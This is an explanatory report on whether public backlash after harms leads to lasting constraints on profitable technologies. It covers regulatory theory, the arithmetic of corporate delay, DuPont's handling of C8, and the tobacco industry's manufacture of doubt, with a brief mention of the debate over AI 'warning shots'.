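# Does Public Backlash After Harms Constrain Highly Profitable Technologies?

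## What counts as backlash and what counts as constraint

Many profitable products have injured their users or people who live and work near them. Cigarettes, leaded gasoline, cars, prescription opioids and social media are among the best-documented examples. In each case, the public eventually saw evidence of the harm, and many people turned against the product or the companies behind it.

Political scientists, historians and lawyers disagree about what public anger achieves after a technology causes harm. Some argue that outrage brings reform because it gives lawmakers a reason to act against an industry they would otherwise leave alone. Others argue that it only delays or reprices a profitable product, because the industry waits for attention to fade, pays what it has to and keeps selling. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence as well, since some people expect "warning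 shots" (AI accidents short of a catastrophe) to win support for rules. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* disputes that expectation.

### Two readings of the same law

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) discusses the old idea that outrage brings reform as the "tragedy narrative". In this narrative, a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials write rules. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) applies the same narrative to cars, television and the internet, and predicts that AI will follow.

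In *Billionaire Backlash*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee give the most detailed recent account of how backlash can lead to regulation. They argue that business lobbying usually beats public opinion because most people's views on regulating companies are latent, meaning people don't act on them. A corporate scandal concentrates attention and makes it embarrassing for politicians to side with the company. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper adds that the public does not supply the details of the reform. Someone who has pushed a proposal for years sees a policy window, a short period in which a blocked law can pass, and gets the proposal through.

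Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of the book, retells two of its main cases. In June 2013 the European Union's draft privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, and the member of the European Parliament in charge of it complained that 80 percent of them came from outside the EU. Four days later newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance and technology companies' part in it. The Parliament passed the law the next March with ten votes against. The American case is the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law to come out of the 2008 financial crisis. Senate Republicans were holding it up in April 2010, when Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for eleven hours about emails in which their staff disparaged the products they were selling to clients. Resistance collapsed almost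 overnight, and the bill became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee stress that opposing the bill had become politically riskier, while nobody in Congress had changed their mind about its substance.

In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Columbia law professor John Coffee (2018) uses the same act to support the opposite view. He describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which a crisis produces a burst of legislation that the industry weakens once public attention fades. Dodd-Frank called for limits on bankers' incentive pay, but regulators drafted rules and never adopted any. Congress also raised the size at which a bank faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. An earlier summary of the argument, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), lists equivocal implementation and tepid enforcement as the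 stages that come before repeal. Industries can also delay legislation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, traces one method to a December 1953 meeting where cigarette executives chose to call for more research instead of directly disputing the findings about smoking.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Culpepper expects that rules written in anger will go too far and that governments will later roll some of them back. Coffee grants that the bank rules still in force in 2018 were better than those before the crisis, that American securities laws of the 1930s survived largely intact for half a century, and that there had been no comparable rollback in Europe. Much of the dispute is about how much of a reform remains, and for how long, so it helps to define the terms before looking at any product.

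### The terms

Backlash means widespread public anger at a product or its makers after a harm becomes known. A standard example is the reaction to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry. According to Culpepper, Americans halved their meat eating within months. Some political scientists use the word more narrowly. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, reserve it for movements that want to return to an earlier state of society, adopt extraordinary goals and tactics, and break into mainstream debate. Anger about unsafe cars would not meet their definition, since few of the angry drivers wanted to return to a society without cars.

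Constraint is a lasting change that companies would not have chosen in what they sell, how they design it, or how much of it people use. Italy's ban on all nuclear power clearly qualifies. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, includes it as a case. A fine does not qualify if the company pays it out of revenue and keeps selling the same product to the same number of people. A tax or safety rule that raises a product's price counts as constraint if people then buy much less of it, but not if they buy nearly as much as before. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building an American nuclear plant to safety oversight, and an increase that large amounts to constraint.

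The lag is the number of years between the first credible public evidence of harm and the first binding rule that reduced it. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured workers. Britain made dust-control rules for asbestos factories in 1931 and decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. The lag is 33 years if the 1931 rules reduced the harm, but much longer if they did little.

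A cosmetic redesign is a product change that answers criticism without reducing the harm, such as the low-tar cigarette, whose smokers compensated by drawing harder. *Policy Shock*, a collection of studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes a similar range in government responses to disasters, from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. Displacement happens when the harm moves to another product, place or group after a constraint takes effect. After Dodd-Frank, American banks moved some of their derivatives trading to foreign subsidiaries that they did not guarantee, and the US regulator said such trades were outside its jurisdiction.

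A binding rule is a law, regulation or court order with penalties, unlike a voluntary pledge. One example is the EU regulation that makes bottlers attach caps to plastic bottles. Liability is a court-enforced duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms that addict children, a verdict that Inquirer's *When harm is engineered* compares to the tobacco cases. Before-sale approval requires a company to show that its product is safe before selling it. American drug makers had no such duty in 1937, when a liquid medicine made with the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). Congress imposed the duty the next year.

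Liability and before-sale approval put different pressure on a profitable company. Under liability, the company can keep selling the product while injured people gather evidence and sue, and if its margins are large enough, it can treat the payments as a running cost. Under before-sale approval, it earns no revenue from the product until it has made its case for approval.

### Five questions for any product

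With these terms in place, five questions are enough to compare one product's history with another's:

1. How long was the lag?
2. Did the product change?
3. Did the harm fall?
4. What happened to sales and profit?
5. Did the harm move elsewhere?

Measuring the lag requires choosing a start date, and hindsight distorts that choice. An early warning that later proved right looks more credible now than it did at the time, when people faced many other warnings, most of which proved unfounded. A long lag may therefore reflect an industry's resistance or honest doubt, and usually reflects some of each.

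Changes in the product and changes in the harm need to be assessed separately because either can happen without the other. A cosmetic redesign changes the product without reducing injuries. Harm can also fall while the product stays the same, because people use it less or doctors get better at treating the injuries. It also matters whether harm is measured as a total or a rate. If people drive more, deaths per mile can fall for decades while total deaths barely change.

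Sales and profit figures distinguish a constraint from a price adjustment. They also show whether a case is a fair test, since a technology that few companies could have made money from is weak evidence of whether public anger can override profit. This is a problem for AI Impacts' three examples of valuable technologies that societies held back: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The value at stake ran from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but much of it would have gone to the public as cleaner air or earlier vaccines. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to temptation.

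Displacement is the easiest item to miss, because the agency that wrote the rule usually counts only injuries in its own territory from the product it regulates.

### Why the claim is hard to test

Nobody can observe what would have happened without public anger, so it is hard to tell how much the anger contributed to a reform. Congress passed the American drug law of 1938 a year after a medicine killed 105 people, but Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the original bill in 1933. In the legislative history *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers counts five years and one day from that introduction to the final step, and writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass. Supporters spent those years trying to keep the provisions they cared about in the bill. The FDA's own account, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, emphasizes Franklin Roosevelt's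 election, which brought in an administration willing to listen, and a new generation of campaigning journalists and consumer groups.

Without the poisonings, a law would probably still have passed around 1938, but a weaker one. The deaths seem to have led to the requirement to show safety before sale, which entered the legislation only after them and was arguably more important than whether a law passed at all. This is a guess, and every claim that a scandal caused a reform relies on a similar guess about what would have happened without the scandal.

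The second difficulty is that famous scandals are not a fair sample. Suppose 100 scandals break out over some period and new rules follow 10 of them. A historian who studies only those 10 will find outrage before reform every time. Now suppose 1,000 similar industries had no scandal, and 100 of them got new rules anyway. The rate is one in ten in both groups, so the scandals made no difference, but the historian could not learn this from the 10 famous cases alone, however carefully they were studied.

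In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes retested the claims of three well-known studies in comparative politics that had looked mainly at countries where the outcome of interest occurred. When she used countries chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed all three times. Research on crises and regulation has the same weakness. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that they picked cases in which some change typically followed the crisis, because they wanted to know how regulation changes and not whether it does. They also note that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy arguably produced no significant new regulation, while the American program against acid rain arrived in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

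Culpepper and Lee, to their credit, include scandals that did not change policy. In 2015 reporters revealed that ExxonMobil's scientists had modeled global warming accurately since the late 1970s, but the scandal had no visible effect on American climate policy. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 did not lead to tighter rules either. They argue that scandals sway people who have not yet made up their minds, whereas Americans already had settled views on climate and interpreted FTX through party loyalties. That may be right, but they proposed it after the outcomes were known, so it needs to be tested on other scandals.

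Other causes may also explain constraints that people credit to outrage. New science can persuade regulators without any public anger. A cheaper or more convenient substitute can make an industry stop defending the old product, and carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters whatever the public thought about lead. Prices can rise for unrelated reasons and reduce use. Some companies may want the rule themselves. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap conclude that producers who hoped to handicap their competitors, and officials who wanted more authority, joined reformers in pushing for the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which popular history attributes to *The Jungle*.

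These causes are hard to separate because outrage can work through them. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and the learning that had lowered costs. An analyst who blames high costs for the decline of nuclear power, and concludes that protest did not matter, overlooks that protest raised the costs. It is just as easy to overstate the effect of a harmful event. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and critics of risky medical trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts cannot tell whether such events turned people against the technology or whether people who were already opposed cited the most memorable example.

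### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories can establish who knew about a harm and when, which proposal already existed, and whether a bill was moving before the scandal broke. The hearing on Goldman Sachs is persuasive because the blockage ended within days of it, which makes slower causes unlikely. Case histories are much less useful for judging how often such things happen, and they become dated. Prospect objects that the strongest examples in *Billionaire Backlash* are at least ten years old, and that news audiences have since split into groups that may never agree on what a scandal means.

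A natural experiment can show cause because chance, or something close to it, exposes one place or period to an event and spares another that is otherwise alike. The second shows what would have happened in the first without the event. A disaster in the same week as a national election gets less coverage than a similar one a month earlier, so if lawmakers respond less to it, the coverage is the likely reason. In most real comparisons, the places or periods differ in other ways too. Coffee compares the United States with Europe after 2008 and finds that reform and retreat were both fast in the United States and slower in Europe. He suggests that no single party or election can capture Brussels as it can Washington. This is plausible, but the two also differ in their banks, courts and voters, which could also explain the difference in pace.

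Statistics across many events show how often scandals and regulation occur, including scandals that nobody remembers. Hail's *Corporate scandals and regulation* describes a timeline of more than 2,000 corporate scandals in 26 countries over more than 200 years. His team counted an average of 4.2 scandals and 2.4 episodes of regulation a year from 1800 to 1969, and 33.1 and 14.7 a year from 1970 to 2015. Part of that increase probably reflects better records. The team also found that scandals tend to come before regulation and regulation before further scandals, so each helps to forecast the other. Hail takes this as a reason to doubt that the rules serve the public well. It could also mean that new rules create new offenses and new inspectors to find them. The forecasting results do not distinguish between these explanations, and the number of rules does not show whether any of them reduced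 harm.

Survey experiments test only the first step, from scandal to public demand for regulation. Researchers randomly assign people to read about either a corporate misdeed or something else, then ask both groups how much regulation they want. Random assignment supplies the missing comparison, which makes the result more trustworthy than almost any historical evidence about this step. The experiments don't test whether politicians respond, whether the law survives lobbying, whether anyone enforces it, or whether fewer people get hurt. They also don't test who hears about the scandal, because the experimenter gives the story to everyone in the first group, while in ordinary life someone has to publish it. Karpf, in *Book review*, raises this problem with Culpepper and Lee's account, which depends on programs such as CBS's *60 Minutes* reaching viewers of both parties. The Ellison family,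 whose fortune comes from the software company Oracle, now owns CBS, and Karpf doubts that billionaires will keep broadcasting scandals in which billionaires are the villains.

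## What theory predicts about profit, outrage and delay

Culpepper and Lee's view that business lobbying usually beats public opinion has a long history in economics and political science. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several writers explained why an industry tends to win, why a scandal can make it lose, and why its losses are often temporary. Their explanations concern lawmakers and voters, but a company must also choose whether to fix a harmful product now or wait to see whether anyone makes it pay. Simple arithmetic shows when waiting is more profitable.

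### Few winners and many losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes tend to organize, while large groups with small individual stakes mostly don't. Suppose five companies together earn an extra $1 billion a year from a harmful design that costs 100 million people $15 each. The public loses $1.5 billion, so a ban would leave the country better off. But each company has $200 million a year at stake and can easily justify hiring lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up an evening for $15. People would also benefit from the ban whether or not they helped win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

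Real harms are spread less evenly than this. Someone who gets kidney cancer from a chemical has lost far more than $15 and has a strong reason to act. But people who fall ill often don't know the cause, and those who do are usually few, sick and scattered.

George Stigler took the argument further in 1971, claiming that an industry will often want regulation and will get it in the form it prefers, because it can offer politicians votes and money in return. He described regulation as "acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit the article with debunking the idea that governments regulate solely to correct market failures in the public interest. Stigler's theory works well for rules that keep out competitors, and it fits Law and Libecap's account of the 1906 food law. It works less well for safety rules that legislators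 pass over an industry's objections.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, tried to cover both cases in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who pays for a policy and who gains from it. Stigler's prediction usually holds when a few companies gain and the public pays a little each. With a safety rule for a profitable product, a few companies pay and many people each gain a little. Wilson thought such rules pass only when a legislator, campaigner or journalist takes up the cause of the unorganized public, and that these advocates often need a scandal or crisis to succeed.

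A scandal helps the public by temporarily changing the incentives Olson describes. Reporters give people information they would never have paid to find, and anger leads people to act when $15 would not. Politicians can win votes by attacking the company, so its donations have less influence. But the company still has $200 million a year at stake after the coverage ends.

### How long attention lasts

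*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article on environmentalism by another economist, Anthony Downs, describes how public interest in a problem fades. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts know about a problem for some time before the public notices it. Then an event alarms people, and they are confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm drops as they learn what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from whatever is causing the harm. Interest declines, a newer problem takes over the headlines, and the old one then gets only occasional attention. Downs expected this pattern for problems that hurt a minority, come from something that benefits a majority or a powerful few, and are too dull to hold an audience. A popular product with slow-acting health effects meets all three conditions.

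Downs argued that the agencies and laws created during public alarm often outlast it and continue to have some effect. John Coffee, by contrast, expects the industry to use the quiet period that follows to weaken them.

The best-known account of what happens at the peak comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers working on American health and transportation policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that three things develop largely independently: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists are developing, and the political mood, which shifts with elections and public opinion. A policy window opens when a problem or a change in politics gives advocates a chance to bring the three together. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when another event distracts them,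 or when nobody has a workable proposal.

In Kingdon's account, public anger does little unless a proposal is ready, as Senator Copeland's drug bill was in 1937. If so, the content of a law depends heavily on what someone has already drafted. The industry can prepare too, and may win acceptance for a voluntary code or a cosmetic redesign if its critics have nothing better ready. Kingdon's evidence came from interviews and case studies, so it cannot show how often disasters lead to laws.

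### Why lawsuits may deter less than rules

If lawmakers do not act, injured people can still sue. In principle, lawsuits could be enough. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would spend money on safety whenever that cost less than the harm it prevented, without a regulator telling it how.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, compares legal liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies often know their own products better than officials do, which favors liability. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed the company's assets or victims may never sue. Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment generally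 need direct regulation.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses this in algebra. Let h be the harm from an accident, y the company's assets, and q the probability that anyone sues. The company takes as much care as it would if the harm were only q × min(h, y), where min means the smaller of the two. Suppose a product could do $10 billion of harm, the company has $2 billion, and the chance of a suit is one in four. The company would behave as if the harm were $500 million, a twentieth of the true figure. Victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source, or because it is so widely dispersed that no one lost enough to make a suit worthwhile.

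Regulation is also imperfect in the model because the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is. It sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones. Shavell therefore finds that combining regulation with liability is usually best. The standard can then be somewhat lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to exceed it. If lawsuits are very unlikely or companies have very few assets, liability adds nothing, and companies take only the care the standard requires.

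### The arithmetic of delay

In Shavell's model the penalty comes immediately, but real penalties often come decades after the decision that caused the harm. In the meantime, the company can invest the money it saved.

Suppose a company saves s dollars a year by keeping a harmful design and earns a yearly return of r on that money. After T years a penalty of F arrives with probability p. The first year's saving has by then earned a return for T − 1 years, the second year's for T − 2 years, and so on down to the last, which has earned nothing. These amounts add up to

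s × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

and delay pays as long as this total is greater than p × F. The table gives the break-even penalty for a company that saves $1 billion a year and earns 8 percent.

| Years until the penalty | Savings without interest | Break-even penalty if payment is certain | Break-even penalty at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 10 | $10 billion | $14.5 billion | $29.0 billion |
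| 20 | $20 billion | $45.8 billion | $91.5 billion |
| 30 | $30 billion | $113.3 billion | $226.6 billion |

The gap between the second and third columns is the return on the delayed payment, and after 20 years it is larger than the savings. If a court then ordered the company to hand over the full $20 billion it had saved, the company would still be about $26 billion ahead.

This also explains why companies spend so much on appeals. Suppose the company expects to pay $45.8 billion at the end of year 20, and its lawyers can postpone the payment by one year. The company earns about $3.7 billion on the money it keeps and saves another $1 billion on the design, so the delay is worth about $4.7 billion.

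Public anger can change the result by making a penalty larger, more likely or earlier. In this example, timing matters most. If a scandal raises the chance of a penalty from 50% to 100%, the break-even penalty halves. If it brings the penalty forward from year 20 to year 5, the break-even penalty falls by almost seven-eighths.

### DuPont and C8

Outsiders rarely see the figures a company had when it made such a choice. DuPont is an exception because lawsuits made thousands of its internal documents public. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use these documents to reconstruct a decision the company made in May 1984.

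DuPont made Teflon with the chemical PFOA, or C8, at a West Virginia plant that released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and landfills between 1951 and 2003. In 1981 the company monitored the babies of seven employees who worked with C8, and two were born with defects of the eyes and nostrils. Employees later quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found C8 in it. By 1984 the company's scientists knew that C8 was toxic to animals, did not break down and built up in human blood. Executives met to decide whether to give up C8, keep it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on and more than doubled production.

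According to the memo from that meeting, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 terms. They estimate that the pollution's cost to human health was $369 million, using deliberately low assumptions that cover only six diseases among 70,000 neighbors of the plant, so building the incinerator was clearly the better choice for the country as a whole.

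Avoiding the harm may not have been worth the cost to DuPont's shareholders. The company paid roughly $470 million in 2005, mainly for a class action over drinking water and the health study and medical monitoring that came with it, and $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 private lawsuits. The study discounts these sums at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, which makes them worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. This is equivalent to the delay formula, which instead carries the savings forward to the date of the penalty. Even a manager who knew how large the payments would be would have gained by spending $18.8 million to avoid them only if the chance of getting caught was above 19 percent.

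The case for giving up C8 altogether was far weaker. Managers thought that replacing it would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk, a loss the study values at about $1.1 billion. Penalties worth $100 million might have led DuPont to adopt a cleaner process, but they would not have justified giving up C8, even if DuPont had been certain of paying them.

Nobody knows what probability DuPont's managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19 percent, citing four lucky breaks. The farmers who first sued, after their cattle died, used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realizing that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The plaintiffs'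 lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which made it possible to link C8 to specific diseases. If these events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

This calculation probably understates DuPont's risk because it covers only the way the company was caught. A leak, a different lawsuit or outside research might also have exposed it. A better argument is that detection was generally poor. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties in 1991 for late reports of chemical risks, companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

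The 19 percent threshold also depends on the inputs. The $18.8 million is what an incinerator would cost if it ran forever, and ending the costs in 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8, lowers the threshold to about 15 percent. Interest rates matter more, and they were unusually high in 1984. At 5 percent interest, DuPont's payments would have been worth about $300 million, and the threshold would have been around 10 percent. Later penalties hardly change the result, since each further $1 billion paid in 2025 would have been worth about $22 million in 1984 at 1984 interest rates.

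### Why courts, regulators and reputation all failed

Courts failed mainly because they were slow. DuPont controlled nearly all the information about C8, and its executives had good reason not to produce more. When its scientists asked for money to study exposure in 1991, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down. After the first suit, DuPont asked for time to investigate and filed many motions and appeals. The largest payment came about 16 years after the first public evidence. If DuPont had made all the payments ten years earlier, their 1984 value would have been $255 million instead of $100 million, and the break-even probability would have fallen to 7.4 percent.

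Courts can offset delay by adding interest to an award, but Shapira and Zingales note that most add only simple interest and that many state laws make even this hard to obtain. They recommend compound interest at the company's cost of debt. If a court made the company repay each year's savings with compound interest at the full return r, only the chance of escaping repayment altogether would matter, not the length of the delay.

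Regulators depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped shape, let companies keep using chemicals already on the market. The EPA could not require tests or impose limits without evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence had to come from the companies. DuPont reported C8 under several names. After the first lawsuit, it set up a team with the regulator to investigate, and the team raised the acceptable level of C8 in water from 1 part per billion to 150. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm DuPont had hired to carry it out, and DuPont hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with the agency.

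Damage to reputation came too late to affect the people responsible. By the time national newspapers took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage that blamed the others for C8. Chad Holliday, who ran the company for most of the 2000s, went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, both of which cited his commitment to sustainability. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising, and some neighbors shunned the families who sued. The victims were people who lived near the factory, not Teflon's customers, so buyers had less reason to stop buying. In 2015 DuPont moved the business into a separate company, Chemours, and referred reporters to it.

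C8 is close to a worst case because the harm was invisible and slow, and only the company knew about it. All three checks would probably work better against a product that injures its own buyers immediately and visibly.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The delay formula treats a company as a single investor, but managers make its decisions. This can make delay more attractive, since a manager who will retire in ten years has little reason to worry about a penalty in 30. Personal liability makes delay less attractive, because a good return for the company does not shorten a prison sentence, and shareholders cannot serve it for the manager. But it is hard to prove that any one person knew enough to be held liable. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who pursued DuPont, accepted that no single person or decision was responsible for the contamination, and the company's chief executive seemed not to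 have known the worst of it.

The threat of a ban can also change a company's decision, because a ban would take away all the profit from the product, not just the savings from the harmful design. DuPont's profit was worth about $1.1 billion and the incinerator cost $18.8 million, so the incinerator would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of an immediate ban by only two percentage points. But a ban was very unlikely in 1984, when the EPA could do little about an older chemical. This suggests that a regulator with a credible power to stop sales can get companies to adopt cheap safety measures when lawsuits cannot.

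The formula also leaves out conscience. Shapira and Zingales say the documents do not show DuPont's leaders consciously deciding to harm anyone. The 1984 memo records a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels, although it omits key findings. The study therefore shows that polluting could have been the profitable choice, but not that anyone at DuPont made that calculation. Self-deception may explain the decision as well as calculation does.

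Some people inside these companies objected. DuPont's own lawyer complained in an email that the company would rather save money than do what was right. An employee at 3M, which supplied C8 to DuPont, took concerns about the chemical to the regulator, and 3M then announced that it would stop making it. Nobody at DuPont went to the regulator, and the company began making its own C8. One former insider later admitted to keeping quiet because the job supported a family.

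## Case history: cigarettes

DuPont could hide what it knew about C8 because few people outside the company were studying the chemical. Cigarette makers had no such advantage. Independent researchers published strong evidence against their product in 1950, newspapers covered the story, and most of the people cigarettes killed were the companies' own customers. The share of American adults who smoke did eventually fall, from 42 percent in the mid-1960s to 9 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). But the decline took 60 years, and the largest American cigarette company now earns more from smoking than it did when twice as many people smoked.

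### From the first studies to the "Frank Statement"

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Two studies in 1950 provided much stronger evidence. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham compared several hundred lung cancer patients with other hospital patients and found far more heavy smokers among those with cancer. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed 709 people with lung cancer and 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds of having lung cancer were therefore about 14 times as high for men who smoked: (647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27).

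Studies like these cannot rule out a hidden cause, such as a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Doll and Hill therefore began following British doctors in 1951 to see who fell ill, and their first results, in 1954, agreed with the hospital studies. By then the industry was already alarmed by an experiment, covered in the press, in which mice developed tumors after Wynder's team painted tobacco tar on their skin.

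On December 14, 1953, the heads of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had avoided such meetings for more than a decade because they feared price-fixing charges, according to Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*. The next day they met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose president, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, declaring that their products were not injurious to health and promising to pay for research and cooperate with public health officials.

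### How the companies kept the question open

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. The cigarette companies did this for more than 40 years.

Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* recounts that Hill's staff began by rejecting personal attacks on scientists and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted. They also distrusted advertising, since readers know an advertiser has something to sell. Scientists had a reputation for being disinterested, so the firm looked for those who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer or had another explanation for it.

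The companies then paid for research that was unlikely to settle the matter. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with the geneticist Clarence Little as its scientific head. Little testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. It did not sponsor studies of disease among smokers either, and Little considered animal experiments irrelevant to humans. In a survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

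This research was useful to the companies as publicity. A booklet questioning the evidence went to 176,800 doctors, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book about science denial. Company spokesmen cited the companies' research spending as proof of good faith and said a verdict should wait for the results. Reporters tended to give both sides equal space, so a few skeptics could make a lopsided dispute look even.

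Cigarette companies kept their own scientists' conclusions private. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, reported that the company had left much of its data unpublished because the data concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer.

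In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the strategy of the past 20 years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". An executive at Brown & Williamson had put it more bluntly a few years earlier: "Doubt is our product". Panzer thought the strategy had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public, and he wanted to offer people specific alternative explanations, such as the theory that smokers differ from nonsmokers in their constitution.

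Some of the early doubt that smoking causes lung cancer was honest. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, when the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, published a report naming smoking as a cause of lung cancer. But she found that the companies had recognized the link in internal documents in the 1950s while denying it in public. After 1964 there was no real disagreement among experts, yet a Reynolds scientist still testified in 1998 that nobody had established that smoking by itself causes disease.

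It is harder to tell how many people the campaign persuaded. In January 1954, the month of the "Frank Statement", 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By 1999 the figure was 92 percent, so the companies eventually lost the argument. But in 1977, a psychologist advising the Federal Trade Commission reported that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous. Even a small doubt can be enough for an addicted smoker to put off quitting, or for a legislator or juror to do nothing.

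### Filters and "light" cigarettes

Filters were the industry's main change to cigarettes. Manufacturers began adding them in the 1950s as the evidence on cancer accumulated, and later made tiny holes in the paper around the filter. When a smoker takes a puff, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke.

The holes greatly reduced the tar measured in official tests. A machine drew one 35-milliliter puff a minute and collected the tar. If half the air in each puff came through the holes, the machine measured roughly half as much tar, and the company could sell the brand as "light". But smokers are addicted to nicotine and tend to adjust their smoking until they get their usual dose. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* describes how they took bigger or more frequent puffs, smoked more cigarettes, or covered the holes with their fingers. Few smokers knew the holes were there,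 and someone who covered all of them in this example would inhale about twice as much tar as the machine measured, even without puffing harder.

Health officials helped promote low-tar cigarettes. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that lower tar and nicotine probably meant less harm, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*. This was a reasonable guess because heavier smokers got more cancer, but it wrongly assumed that the machines used to test cigarettes measured what people inhaled.

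Later studies found no difference in lung cancer deaths between smokers of "light" and regular brands, according to *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother*, and some worried smokers appear to have switched to "light" brands when they would otherwise have quit. A 2014 Surgeon General's report concluded that changes in the design and composition of cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a cancer that often starts in the outer parts of the lung. The evidence did not show which changes were responsible, but it suggested that ventilated filters and higher levels of certain cancer-causing chemicals in the tobacco had played a role. One proposed explanation is that deeper puffs carry smoke farther into the lungs.

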